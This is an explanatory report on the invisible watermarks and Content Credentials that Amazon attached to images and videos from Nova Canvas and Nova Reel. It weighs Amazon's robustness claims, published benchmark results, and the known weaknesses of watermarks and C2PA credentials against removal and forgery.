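# Watermarks and Content Credentials in Amazon Nova Canvas and Nova Reel

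## The White House pledge and the two ways of marking AI images

Amazon Nova Canvas and Amazon Nova Reel were generative AI models that Amazon began offering to businesses in December 2024. Nova Canvas made still images from written descriptions and could edit existing pictures. Nova Reel made short videos from text and, optionally, a reference image. Nova Canvas launched on 3 December 2024 and had an end-of-life date of 30 September 2026, according to *Nova Canvas*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Nova Reel reached its end of life the same day, and requests to it now return an error, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*.

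Customers reached both models through Amazon Bedrock, a platform on which AWS sells access to its own AI models and those of other companies. The customer's software sends a request to Bedrock, Amazon's computers run the model, and the customer receives the finished file. In *Amazon Nova Canvas*, a document on the model's uses and limits, AWS described the model as "designed for enterprise use cases", and it used the same words for Nova Reel. A year before the Nova launch, Amazon (2023) listed the advertising group Dentsu, BMW and the travel publisher Lonely Planet among the companies using Bedrock. Most people who see an advertising agency's pictures are members of the public, who have no AWS account and no easy way to find out which software made the pictures.

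AWS gave three reasons for adding a mark inside the file: to reduce the spread of misinformation, to help with copyright protection and to track how people use the content. A visible label could serve the first purpose, but it would spoil a product photograph and anyone could crop it off. Amazon instead used two techniques for recording provenance, meaning where media came from and how it was made or changed. They are an invisible watermark in the pixels and a signed record in the file, known as Content Credentials. In January 2025 Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, that both Nova models used the watermark and that Nova Canvas also had the signed record.

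### How an invisible watermark works

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its brightness and colour. An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes to those numbers, too faint for people to see but detectable by software designed to find it. Watermark designs vary, and Amazon did not describe the one it announced for its earlier image model in November 2023. Gizmodo wrote at the time that it was unclear what kind of watermark it was.

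The owner of the image generator first picks a secret random pattern that gives each pixel a value *w* of +1 or −1. To mark a picture, the software multiplies each pixel's *w* by a small number *a* and adds the result to the pixel's brightness *x*. The new brightness is *y* = *x* + *aw*, so some pixels become slightly brighter and others slightly darker.

To check a file later, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pattern's value at that spot and takes the average over all *N* pixels:

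*s* = (1/*N*) Σ *yw*

In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so the score *s* is close to zero. Marking the picture adds *a* to every pixel's contribution, because *w* times *w* is always 1, so the score is close to *a*. The imperfect cancellation leaves a random remainder, typically about σ/√*N*, where σ is the spread of brightness values in the picture.

Suppose the image measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and σ is 50. The remainder is then about 50/1,024, or 0.05. A watermark that changes each pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, adds 1 to the score, about 20 times the remainder. Software can therefore easily detect a watermark in a large image even when it is too weak for people to see.

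The operator must also choose a threshold above which the detector reports a watermark. A threshold of four times the remainder, about 0.2 here, would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked picture in 30,000, a share called the false positive rate. If compressing a marked picture removes 70 per cent of the signal, the score drops to about 0.3 and the detector still finds the watermark. If compression removes 90 per cent, the score drops to about 0.1 and the detector misses the watermark. The operator could lower the threshold to catch such cases, but the detector would then wrongly flag more unmarked pictures. A watermark's robustness is how much editing it can take before detection fails.

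Commercial systems are usually more elaborate. Many use one neural network to embed the signal and another to read it, but they still compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Some detectors also report a confidence score, a graded estimate of how likely the watermark is to be present.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are metadata, or data about the file that travels with it, and do not change the visible picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains the format. Amazon was on its steering committee by January 2025. The software that produces an image creates the metadata in four steps.

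1. It collects statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover how the file came into being, who made it, what edits it has been through and what device captured it.
2. It ties the record to the file's contents with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different string. The stored hash acts as a fingerprint of this one file. C2PA calls such a link a "hard binding".
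3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public certificate can confirm that the holder of the key made the signature and that nobody has altered the claim since.
4. It packs assertions, claim and signature together into a unit that C2PA calls a manifest, and stores this with the image.

A program that checks the file computes the hash again, compares it with the stored one, verifies the signature and looks up who signed. The two hashes either match or do not, so the hash check needs no score or threshold.

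A valid credential shows that a particular signer vouched for particular statements about exactly this file, but not that the statements are true. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the current form of the standard, every decision about trust is based on the signer's identity. Someone who reads in an Amazon credential that an Amazon model made a picture has good evidence that Amazon made the claim, but is relying on Amazon's word that it is true.

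Changing a single bit breaks the hash's binding, as Simmons and Winograd (2024) point out in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, and social media platforms routinely convert uploaded videos. The metadata is also fairly easy to remove. They propose combining the two techniques. The watermark would hold only a web address and a timeline, which software would use to fetch the original signed manifest, and the signature would remain the sole basis for trust. Simmons and Winograd work for Verance, a watermarking company, so their finding that provenance needs watermarks suits their employer. Still, they openly assume that any intermediary can alter or strip a watermark, and they treat its contents as untrusted until a signature confirms them.

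### What a missing mark means

If a detector finds Amazon's watermark, an Amazon model probably generated the picture or an earlier version of it, although the result could be a false positive or the watermark could be forged. A valid credential supports the same conclusion and adds details. Neither shows whether the picture is misleading, since an honest advertisement and a hoax would carry the same marks.

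Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence of an image's origin than finding one. AWS's demonstration of its first detector, which was for its earlier Titan Image Generator, is an example. In *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, the AWS employee Antje Barth tried the detector on two AI-generated images. It labeled a green iguana from Titan "GENERATED" with high confidence. It returned "NOT_GENERATED" for a meerkat she had made with Stable Diffusion XL, another company's model on the same Bedrock platform. The detector had worked correctly, because the meerkat had no Titan watermark. But a newspaper editor who didn't know the image's origin could easily have taken that result as confirmation that it was a real photograph. Barth concluded only that the image most likely did not come from Titan.

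Even the narrower conclusion depends on the watermark's robustness, since a Titan image that had lost its mark would give the same result. Content Credentials have a similar limitation. AWS told customers in its user guide, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, that a public checking site should identify Titan images "unless the metadata has been removed". A file without credentials may be a photograph, an image from a generator that never adds them, or an Amazon image that has passed through a program that discards metadata.

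### The provenance clause of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments, and the fifth is about provenance.

The pledge's stated aim is that users should be able to understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The companies agreed to "develop robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems", so each could choose watermarks, provenance data or both. The mark had to identify the service or model that created the content, but did not need to identify the user. The companies also pledged to work with one another and with standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

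Whichever technique they chose, the companies would "also develop tools or APIs" for determining whether a particular piece of content came from their system. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. This part of the pledge does not specify who should have access to such a tool. On a narrow reading, a detector for a company's own paying customers would be enough. The stated aim of helping "users" fits that reading if users are the people who operate the model, but the aim would then make little sense, because they already know where their pictures came from. The document's introduction also favours a wider reading, since it presents the whole matter as part of a duty to "do right by the public".

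Amazon published its own list of the commitments the same day. The list included the headline of the provenance clause, with "determine" in place of "understand", but left out the sentence about tools.

The clause excludes audiovisual content that people can readily tell from reality, and content that companies design to be recognisable as the work of their AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It covers only publicly available systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking, so companies had no duty to mark the output of older systems.

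The most important limit is in a note on scope at the top of the list. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" of July 2023. The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. A company that released an image generator no more powerful than DALL-E 2 could therefore have argued that the clause did not apply to it.

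That argument would have been awkward for Amazon to make about Nova Canvas. At the launch, Amazon (2024) reported that the model had outperformed DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, in side-by-side human evaluations by a third party. If so, Nova Canvas was past the frontier that the White House had described. Nova Reel is harder to place because the White House's examples included no video generator. But Amazon called it "state-of-the-art", and the clause covers visual content of every kind, so it most naturally applies to both models.

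The commitments were not binding. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The text sets no penalty for a company that falls short and no deadline for the provenance clause. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) noted the lack of detail about who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that many details remained open and that it was unclear how much force voluntary commitments would have. In practice, enforcement consisted of outsiders comparing each company's promises with what it then released.

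### The Titan precedent

The clause first became relevant to an Amazon release four months later, on 28 November 2023, when the company opened a preview of the Titan Image Generator. Every image had an invisible watermark by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator foundation model in Amazon Bedrock now available* (2023). Amazon presented the watermark as "building on the commitments AWS made earlier this year at the White House" and did not invoke the limit on scope. An AWS vice president said that nobody could crop or compress the mark out, but Gizmodo found no explanation of how an outsider might check for it. On 23 April 2024, AWS (2024) made watermark detection generally available in the Bedrock console, the web page where customers manage the service, and released an API as a preview. Customers could upload an image and receive a result with a confidence score. AWS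 intended the detector for news organisations, risk analysts and fraud-detection teams as well as content creators, though all of them would have to go through Bedrock. On 20 September 2024, AWS began attaching Content Credentials to every Titan image, as described in *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). These were signed records of the model, the platform and the type of task, and anyone could read them by dropping the file into Verify, a public website. Ten weeks later, Amazon launched Nova Canvas and Nova Reel.

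## Amazon's case: what it promised and what it delivered

Amazon set out its reasons for watermarking a year before Nova, when it launched the Titan Image Generator. Vasi Philomin, AWS's vice president for generative AI, told The Verge that the watermark was part of the commitments Amazon had signed with the White House that July (*Amazon joins AI image creation fray with new model*, 2023). Amazon wanted the mark to show that an image was made by AI, and specifically by Titan, without spoiling the picture or slowing its generation. It also wanted a mark that "cannot be cropped or compressed out".

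Philomin was describing what Amazon had set out to build, but other outlets presented his words as a claim about how the finished watermark performed. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023) has him saying without qualification that the watermark "will not interfere with the visual" and cannot be cropped or compressed out. Gizmodo's report was similar. His colleague Swami Sivasubramanian also spoke of design, calling the watermarks "designed to be tamper-resistant", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Neither man offered test results in these reports.

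Philomin also defended offering detection only through an API. He told The Verge that Titan was a model for developers to build on, so those developers would choose how to tell their own users where an image came from. This leaves Amazon's customers to decide whether to tell the public about the watermark.

### The statements of December 2024

Amazon made its broadest claim about Nova in the launch press release of 3 December 2024, where it wrote that watermarking in Nova Canvas "allows the source of an image to always be traced". It listed watermarking among Nova Reel's safety controls without making a similar claim, and it did not mention Content Credentials for either model. Taken literally, the claim about Canvas goes beyond what a watermark can do, because any detector with a threshold will miss some marked files after enough editing. Tracing an image also requires a detector, which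 Amazon did not announce in the release.

In the same release, the stock library 123RF was using both models, and Shutterstock planned to add Nova Canvas to its own image generator. Tracing might matter for these customers because many people handle stock pictures before the public sees them.

Amazon was more exact the next day, in Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, a post on the company's research site:

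- The image watermark was robust to rotation, resizing, colour inversion, flipping and "other efforts to remove the watermark".
- The video watermark was in every frame, and both the mark and its detector withstood H.264 compression.
- Nova Canvas images would also have Content Credentials.
- A detection API for images and videos would come to Bedrock "soon" and would give confidence scores.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a technical report by Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence group, repeats most of this, including the four image edits, but leaves out the "other efforts to remove the watermark". Anyone can rotate or flip a picture in a phone's photo app, often without knowing that it has a watermark. Deliberate removal is a much harder test, and that phrase in the blog post is Amazon's only claim to have passed it.

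Amazon also tied Nova's watermark less closely to the White House commitments than it had tied Titan's. In the post, Amazon Science cited the commitments as a reason for having outside firms test the models' safety, but did not cite them in the part on watermarking. The technical report mentions them once in general terms and once in connection with outside testing. It presents the watermark as a measure for transparency, one of Amazon's eight principles of responsible AI.

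### What the robustness claims mean

The technical report has little detail on how the watermark works. Amazon wrote only that it adds the watermark "during the image or video generation process". Nova Canvas and Nova Reel are latent diffusion models, which start from random noise in a compressed form of the image, remove the noise step by step guided by the text prompt, and then use a decoder to expand the result into pixels. Amazon could have altered the starting noise or built the watermark into the decoder, and the choice affects which edits the watermark can withstand.

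All four named edits would defeat a simple detector that compares each pixel's brightness with a secret pattern. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees moves the pixels away from their pattern values, so the positive and negative terms cancel and the score drops to about zero, even though the whole mark is still in the picture. Flipping and resizing have the same effect. Colour inversion turns each brightness *y* into 255 − *y*, which reverses the sign of the mark, so the score becomes about −*a* instead of *a*.

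The detector can undo each possible edit and test again. Four right-angle positions, each with or without a flip and with or without inversion, require 16 tests. If a single test wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 30,000, then 16 tests could flag up to 16 in 30,000, or about one in 1,900. Odd angles and arbitrary sizes would need many more tests. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the watermarks that compression has also weakened. Developers can instead train a neural network on edited pictures until it detects watermarks despite the edits, though they still have to weigh missed marks against false alarms.

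A robustness claim is hard to judge without knowing the share of edited files in which the detector finds the mark and the false positive rate at the same detector setting. Amazon gave neither figure in the blog post or in the technical report's passage on watermarking.

The video claim concerns H.264, a video compression standard so common that a watermark it destroyed would have little use online. The compression software divides each frame into small blocks and predicts each block from its surroundings or from neighbouring frames. It converts the difference between the prediction and the real block into frequencies, rounds the numbers, and stores only the result. The rounding tends to discard faint, fine detail, and an invisible watermark may consist largely of such detail.

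Marking every frame is a sensible precaution because a short clip cut from a longer video still carries the mark, and a detector can combine the evidence from many frames. At launch, Nova Reel made six-second videos at 24 frames per second, or 144 frames. If the random remainders in those frames were independent, averaging the scores would shrink the remainder by a factor of 12 (√144). Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the gain would be smaller. H.264 compression can cause anything from almost no visible loss to severe damage, depending on its settings, and Amazon did not say which settings its watermark had withstood.

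### The promised detector

In the technical report, Amazon wrote that the detection API would "enable anyone to easily detect the watermarks" and would be available "soon after launch". Amazon Science described the same API as part of Bedrock, which fits the report only if "anyone" means anyone with an AWS account. On a more generous reading, the report's wording matches the White House pledge's aim of helping users recognise AI-generated content. Neither the report nor Amazon Science gave a date for the API. With Titan, almost five months passed between the preview of the model and the preview of its detection API.

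Amazon Science presented confidence scores as an advance on systems that answer only yes or no, though Amazon's own Titan detector already gave a confidence level with its verdict. The new parts were support for video and a score meant to indicate how much someone had edited the file, even with another company's software.

A score below that of an untouched watermarked picture shows that the file has been changed, but a score near zero could also come from a photograph that never had a watermark. The score can therefore measure editing only while enough of the watermark remains for the detector to be sure it is there.

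### Content Credentials, first for images and then for video

At launch, Amazon announced Content Credentials only for Nova Canvas. This was still an improvement on Titan, because Nova Canvas had credentials from the start, while Titan's images had none for almost ten months after the preview. During that time, as ETCentric noted, the technology site VentureBeat had criticised Amazon for departing from a system that other technology companies had adopted.

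When AWS opened Nova Canvas and Nova Reel to customers in its Tokyo region, it still described their provenance feature as "watermarking for traceability" (*Amazon Nova Creative Models now available in Asia Pacific*, 2025). On 7 April 2025 it announced Reel 1.1, which could make videos of up to two minutes. It added Content Credentials later, to Reel 1.1 videos made from 17 June 2025 onwards, according to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1*, a summary on a site that collects AWS announcements.

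Customers had therefore been making Reel videos without credentials for more than six months, including the first ten weeks of version 1.1. A journalist who received one of those videos could not have used a public credential checker to learn its origin. Its only provenance mark was the watermark, which requires a matching detector to read.

### What AWS documented in mid-2025

AWS (2024) published AI Service Cards for both models in December 2024. The cards set out each service's intended uses, design, test results and limits, and AWS revises them as the service changes. The July 2025 versions describe both models after Reel received Content Credentials.

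In the Nova Canvas card, current as of 2 July 2025, AWS wrote that the model "applies an invisible watermark to all images it generates". AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), current as of 16 July, makes the same statement about all videos that model generates. These claims are believable because the models run on Amazon's own computers. A person who downloads an image generator can delete the code that adds a watermark, but a Bedrock customer receives only the finished file.

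The Canvas card, however, applies to use through Bedrock. Individuals could also try certain Nova models on a public website, nova.amazon.com, and AWS cautioned that not all of the card applied there. AWS did not specify in that warning whether watermarking was an exception.

Credentials from Nova Canvas recorded the model, the platform and the type of task, while those from Reel 1.1 recorded only the model and the platform. The type of task matters because Nova Canvas could edit real photographs as well as generate images. For example, a customer could upload a photograph of a woman and have the model change her dress or replace the street behind her with a beach. An invisible watermark would show that Nova Canvas had been involved, but not necessarily that much of the picture was still a photograph. A credential that records an editing task gives the viewer a hint of this.

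Reel had a similar ambiguity but no such hint. Customers could supply an image as a video's opening frame, and that image might be a photograph of a real place or event. The credential recorded only the model and the platform, so a viewer could not tell from it whether the video had started from a photograph or from text alone.

AWS kept to Philomin's division of labour on telling the public. It wrote in both cards that, where appropriate, customers "should consider disclosing" their use of machine learning to the people it affects. A customer could publish Nova pictures without any visible label and not go against this advice.

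The table compares Amazon's promises with the record up to July 2025. The launch promises come from the press release and Amazon Science, and the last column draws mainly on the two Service Cards.

| Promise | Date | Documented delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible watermark in Nova Canvas images | 3 December 2024 | In all images the model generates |
| Invisible watermark in Nova Reel videos, in every frame | 3 December 2024; "every frame" added on 4 December | In all videos the model generates; the card does not mention frames |
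| Image watermark withstands rotation, resizing, colour inversion, flipping and removal efforts | 4 December 2024 | No test results in the card's entry on watermarking |
| Video watermark withstands H.264 compression | 4 December 2024 | No test results in the card's entry on watermarking |
| Content Credentials for Nova Canvas | 4 December 2024 | Yes, with model, platform and type of task |
| Content Credentials for Nova Reel | Not promised at launch | Reel 1.1 only, for videos made from 17 June 2025, with model and platform |
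| Detection API for images and videos, with confidence scores | 4 December 2024, for release "soon" | Both cards refer to a "detection solution" for customers |

All of this is Amazon's own account, but outsiders could check some parts more easily than others. Anyone with an unaltered Nova Canvas image could look for its credentials on the Verify website. But they needed Amazon's detector to check images for the watermark that Amazon said every image had.

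The lack of figures on robustness stands out because AWS published precise ones for other safeguards in the same cards. AWS reported that Nova Canvas blocked 98.8 per cent of about 3,000 prompts that asked for harmful images. For Reel 1.1, it reported a block rate of 96.4 per cent on 1,300 prompts and said that 92.1 per cent of harmless prompts got through. A reader needs both numbers to judge a filter, since one that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first and fail on the second. To judge a watermark, a reader would need its detection rate after each kind of edit and its false positive rate on unmarked files.

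## Do the marks survive editing and forgery?

Most changes to a picture are made for innocent reasons, such as when a website compresses it or a designer crops it to fit a page. But someone may also try to remove the mark to pass off an AI picture as a photograph, or forge the mark to make a real photograph look AI-generated.

Amazon Science made no claim about forgery. It named some edits, but neither Amazon's launch documents nor the Service Cards give detection or false positive rates for them. The AWS Service Card for Canvas has an entry called "Robustness", but its scores measure how well the pictures match their prompts.

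No independent test of the Nova watermark seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from tests of watermarks whose code anyone can download, and these watermarks are imperfect stand-ins for commercial ones. Google and Meta have published papers and code for their watermarks, but *AI Watermarking* (2026) says it is unclear how closely these match what the companies deploy.

### A worked example

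Suppose a watermark consists of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 48 bits from a file, compares them with the expected bits, and reports a watermark if at least 41 match. This is an illustration, not Amazon's scheme.

If each bit matches with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the file passes is

*P* = Σ C(48, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(48 − *i*), summed from *i* = 41 to 48

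where C(48, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits match.

In an unmarked picture, each bit the detector reads matches only by chance, so *p* is 0.5. Of the 281 trillion possible strings of 48 bits, about 88 million match in 41 places or more, so an unmarked picture is mistaken for a marked one about 3 times in 10 million. Suppose editing a marked picture leaves each bit right with probability 0.8. On average about 38 bits will match, fewer than the 41 needed, and the detector will find the watermark only about 23 per cent of the time.

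The operator could accept fewer matches:

| Matches required, out of 48 | Unmarked pictures that pass by chance | Marked pictures found if each bit survives with probability 0.9 | Marked pictures found if each bit survives with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 in 10 million | 90% | 23% |
| 38 | 3 in 100,000 | 99% | 64% |
| 36 | 4 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 85% |

A looser threshold detects more damaged watermarks, but it also accepts more unmarked pictures whose strings match by chance. If a social network checked 100 million real photographs, it would wrongly flag about 31 of them with a threshold of 41 and about 36,000 with a threshold of 36.

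Detection rates can also fall sharply. With the strict threshold, the detector finds 90 per cent of marked pictures when each bit survives with probability 0.9, but under a quarter when the probability is 0.8. A watermark might therefore survive compression at one setting and usually go undetected at a slightly harsher one, so the H.264 settings that Amazon left out matter a lot.

### Ordinary edits

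*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. The three researchers tested openly available watermarks at various strengths, in 25 configurations for images and seven for video. They marked 85 images and six 2.5-second video clips, edited the copies and counted how many bits the detector still read correctly. The 14 image edits included compression, shrinking, blurring and cropping, and all eight video edits involved compression. The researchers work for a provenance software company, but it did not develop any of the watermarks they tested.

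The benchmark's main test for images was JPEG compression at quality 75, a common default when people share pictures. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that nearly every platform re-encodes images as JPEGs on upload, which makes the test realistic. Eighteen of the 25 image configurations met the benchmark's standards, which included reading at least 95 per cent of bits correctly after this compression. All 18 also survived resizing, blur and changes in brightness. An older method without a neural network fell to 51.8 per cent after compression, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

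Cropping was much harder to survive. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept only the central quarter of each picture's area, the share of bits read correctly fell to about 50 per cent for two widely used watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal. It was still 82.6 per cent for Meta's PixelSeal and 96.4 per cent for the Watermark Anything Model.

A result of 82.6 per cent would usually be too low for the 48-bit example, but PixelSeal has 256 bits. Using the same binomial sum, the researchers calculated that 167 matches, or 65 per cent, were enough to keep accidental matches below one in a million. Chance agreement above 65 per cent is much more likely over 48 coin tosses than over 256. A longer watermark can therefore lose a larger share of its bits and still be detectable, but fitting more bits into a picture has drawbacks. A design with 1,024 bits failed the compression test on small images.

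The calculation also assumes that bits fail independently, but in practice they do not. The Watermark Anything Model, at its default strength, kept 99.4 per cent of its 32 bits after JPEG compression. If the errors were independent, about 99.9 per cent of pictures would have met its threshold of 30 matching bits. Only 97.6 per cent did, because the errors were concentrated in a few pictures. A watermark can therefore have a high average and still do badly on some pictures, so Amazon would need to report results for different kinds of picture as well as an overall rate.

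For video, the main test was H.264 compression at a common default setting. At their default strengths, PixelSeal and Video Seal each recovered fewer than 95 per cent of the bits on one of the six clips, though every clip still had far more than 167 matching bits. Doubling the strength fixed the weak clips but made the watermark more visible. PixelSeal's visual quality score fell from 95.5 to 86.0 out of 100. Raising Video Seal's strength much further made it less robust, because the compression damaged the stronger pattern. Amazon's claim that Nova Reel's watermark withstands H.264 is plausible at ordinary settings, since the free alternatives survived it, but six short clips are weak evidence for video in general.

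Amazon's claim about rotation is harder to assess because Amazon did not specify the angles. In a separate experiment with product photographs, a 5-degree rotation defeated TrustMark. Video Seal survived 5-degree and 90-degree rotations of video.

The benchmark also shows that false positives depend heavily on the rule for declaring a match. TrustMark's own detector reports a watermark whenever its error correction can turn the bits it reads into any valid code. It did so at least once for 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. When the researchers required 74 of 100 bits to match one expected code, none of those images counted as a match. Even so, zero errors on 85 images cannot rule out a false positive rate of around 4 per cent. The researchers calculated that they would need 3,688 unmarked images with no errors to show that the rate was below one in 1,000.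 Amazon could have run a test of that size, since its filter tests for Nova Canvas were nearly as large.

These results do not carry over directly to Nova. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only watermarks that software adds to a finished picture, while Amazon built Nova's into the generation process. They also did not test colour inversion, one of the four edits that Amazon named.

### Removal and forgery

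A watermark that survives ordinary edits may not survive a deliberate attack. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows exactly how it works. Amazon kept the details of its watermark secret, which denies attackers that knowledge but also prevents outsiders from judging the design.

Secrecy may not be enough to protect the watermark from removal. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. It also cites a 2024 competition whose winning system removed a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether Nova's watermark belongs to the class that the proof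 covers. Still, these results give good reason to doubt Amazon's unqualified claim that the mark is robust to "other efforts to remove" it, at least until Amazon explains which efforts it tried.

The closest evidence on Nova comes from its predecessor, the Titan Image Generator. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found that outsiders could remove Titan's watermark and forge it on other images. AWS had patched the flaw by 13 September of that year. This does not show that Nova had the same flaw, since Nova Canvas launched almost twelve weeks later and Amazon described Nova's detection system as new. *WMCopier* (2025) also reported that Titan's detector misidentified forged images, including ordinary photographs, as Titan's output. The test was possible because AWS had opened the detector to customers.

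Forgery matters because it can discredit real pictures. A company embarrassed by a real photograph of a spill at its factory could point to a forged watermark as proof that AI made the picture. A low false positive rate doesn't protect against this, because it measures only accidental matches. The detector in the 48-bit example wrongly flags 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures, but it would also flag any real photograph onto which someone had successfully copied the 48 bits.

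### What happens to Content Credentials

Content Credentials are harder to forge than a watermark, because a forger needs a signing key that checking programs trust, but they are much easier to lose. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically, partly to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, 2025). Users can also remove it before posting, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) calls a fundamental issue with C2PA's approach. The approach works best where nobody is trying to deceive and most websites preserve and display the metadata.

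Missing marks are also not unusual. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking.

Credentials that survive can also mislead. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the C2PA specifications and the programs that check credentials. The specifications make two security claims. One is that a checking program can detect tampering with the credentials, and the other is that it can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded from protection. The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves neither. Their main findings were:

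- C2PA does not require checking programs to find out whether the signer's certificate has been revoked, so someone with a stolen key could go on signing files.
- An attacker can replace the record of when a file was signed without detection.
- Approved checking programs sometimes disagree. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer had used the camera to sign an AI image. One program later called the signature valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
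- Some credentials stop working with age. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues did not report testing any Nova files. Problems with excluded data, such as a camera's location, matter less for Nova's pictures because they never came from a camera. Expiry could matter more, because the pictures may circulate for years after Amazon retired the models. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, and note that its latest version, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They also call provenance signals a useful partial step, so they mainly object that people have adopted the system too early and expected too much of it.

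### When the two marks disagree

Using both techniques creates a further problem, because neither the credential checker nor the watermark detector checks for the other mark. Nemecek and colleagues took 500 AI-generated images with PixelSeal watermarks and produced versions with valid credentials that described only human editing. Each file passed both checks, even though its watermark identified it as AI-generated. They did not need to break any cryptography, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

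The public Verify website, which AWS recommended for checking Nova's credentials, showed one of these images as human-edited. It warned only that it did not recognise the signer, because the researchers had used their own certificate. A designer could cause a similar contradiction by accident, because an editing program can sign a picture without checking it for a watermark.

The remedy was a joint check that compared the two results. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 contradictory ones, 1,500 of which had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The score was perfect partly because the researchers controlled both the marking and the checking, and used a single, very robust watermark. Editing could erase a weaker watermark, leaving only the misleading credentials and no contradiction to detect. A joint check of Nova pictures would also require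 access to Amazon's detector.

### The case for layered marks

Defenders of these marks can accept most of the criticism and still argue that the marks are worth having, because most people who handle a picture are not trying to hide its origin. Suppose an advertising agency makes a picture with Nova Canvas and sends the file to a client, who can read in the credentials that an Amazon model made it. The client then posts the picture on a social network, which strips the metadata, including the credentials, and compresses the image. When a stranger saves a copy and posts it elsewhere, the watermark may well remain, since good watermarks survive compression.

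Rijsbosch and colleagues say more generally that signed metadata is easy to lose, but that combining it with watermarks and fingerprints is more robust. A fingerprint here is a short code that software computes from a picture's appearance and looks up in a database of known pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the benefit of combining a watermark with a fingerprint. Across a range of edits, many of them severe, the TrustMark watermark identified 62 per cent of image copies, a fingerprint identified 61 per cent, and at least one of the two identified 69 per cent.

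Combining the two techniques helped, but less than their separate figures might suggest, because the same edits often defeated both. These included large crops, screenshots and rotations of 15 degrees or more. If the techniques had failed independently, at least one would have worked for about 85 per cent of copies. Credentials and watermarks probably fail together less often, because stripping metadata doesn't change the pixels, but a screenshot removes the credentials and may also damage the watermark.

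C2PA also allows the watermark to hold a code that can be used to find the lost credentials, much as Simmons and Winograd proposed for broadcasts. The watermark must then be read more accurately, because one wrong digit may make the lookup fail. At the benchmark's recommended strength, every PixelSeal image passed the matching test after JPEG compression, but only 31.8 per cent had all 256 bits correct. Error correction can repair wrong bits, and TrustMark, which uses it, recovered the full code every time at its default strength. Amazon did not describe Nova's watermark as holding such a code, so a Nova Canvas picture stripped of its metadata would probably lose its record of the task type permanently.

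The argument from honest users suits Nova's customers, who were mostly businesses with little reason to hide how they made an advertisement. It is weaker as a defence of AWS's stated aim of reducing disinformation, because people who make fakes on purpose have the strongest reason to remove the marks. The marks might still have some value, since some hoaxers are careless and the people who share a hoax usually do not know there is a mark to remove.

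## Could outsiders check the marks, and did Amazon keep its pledge?

The case for layered marks depends on people being able to read them when they come across a picture. Free public tools could read Content Credentials as long as the metadata stayed in the file, but reading the watermark required Amazon's own detector. AWS documented a detector for Nova Canvas images, as a preview inside Bedrock. The Bedrock user guide described none for Nova Reel videos.

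### The detector that AWS documented

In December 2024 Amazon promised that an API to check both images and videos would come "soon". The best evidence of what followed is the Bedrock user guide's page on the older Titan Image Generator. On 29 August 2026, AWS described watermark detection there as a "public preview release" that found marks from Titan and Nova Canvas. AWS did not say when it added Canvas, so customers may have had the tool for a year or more by then. But the API was still in preview 28 months after AWS first released the preview for Titan, and Nova Canvas had only a month of availability left.

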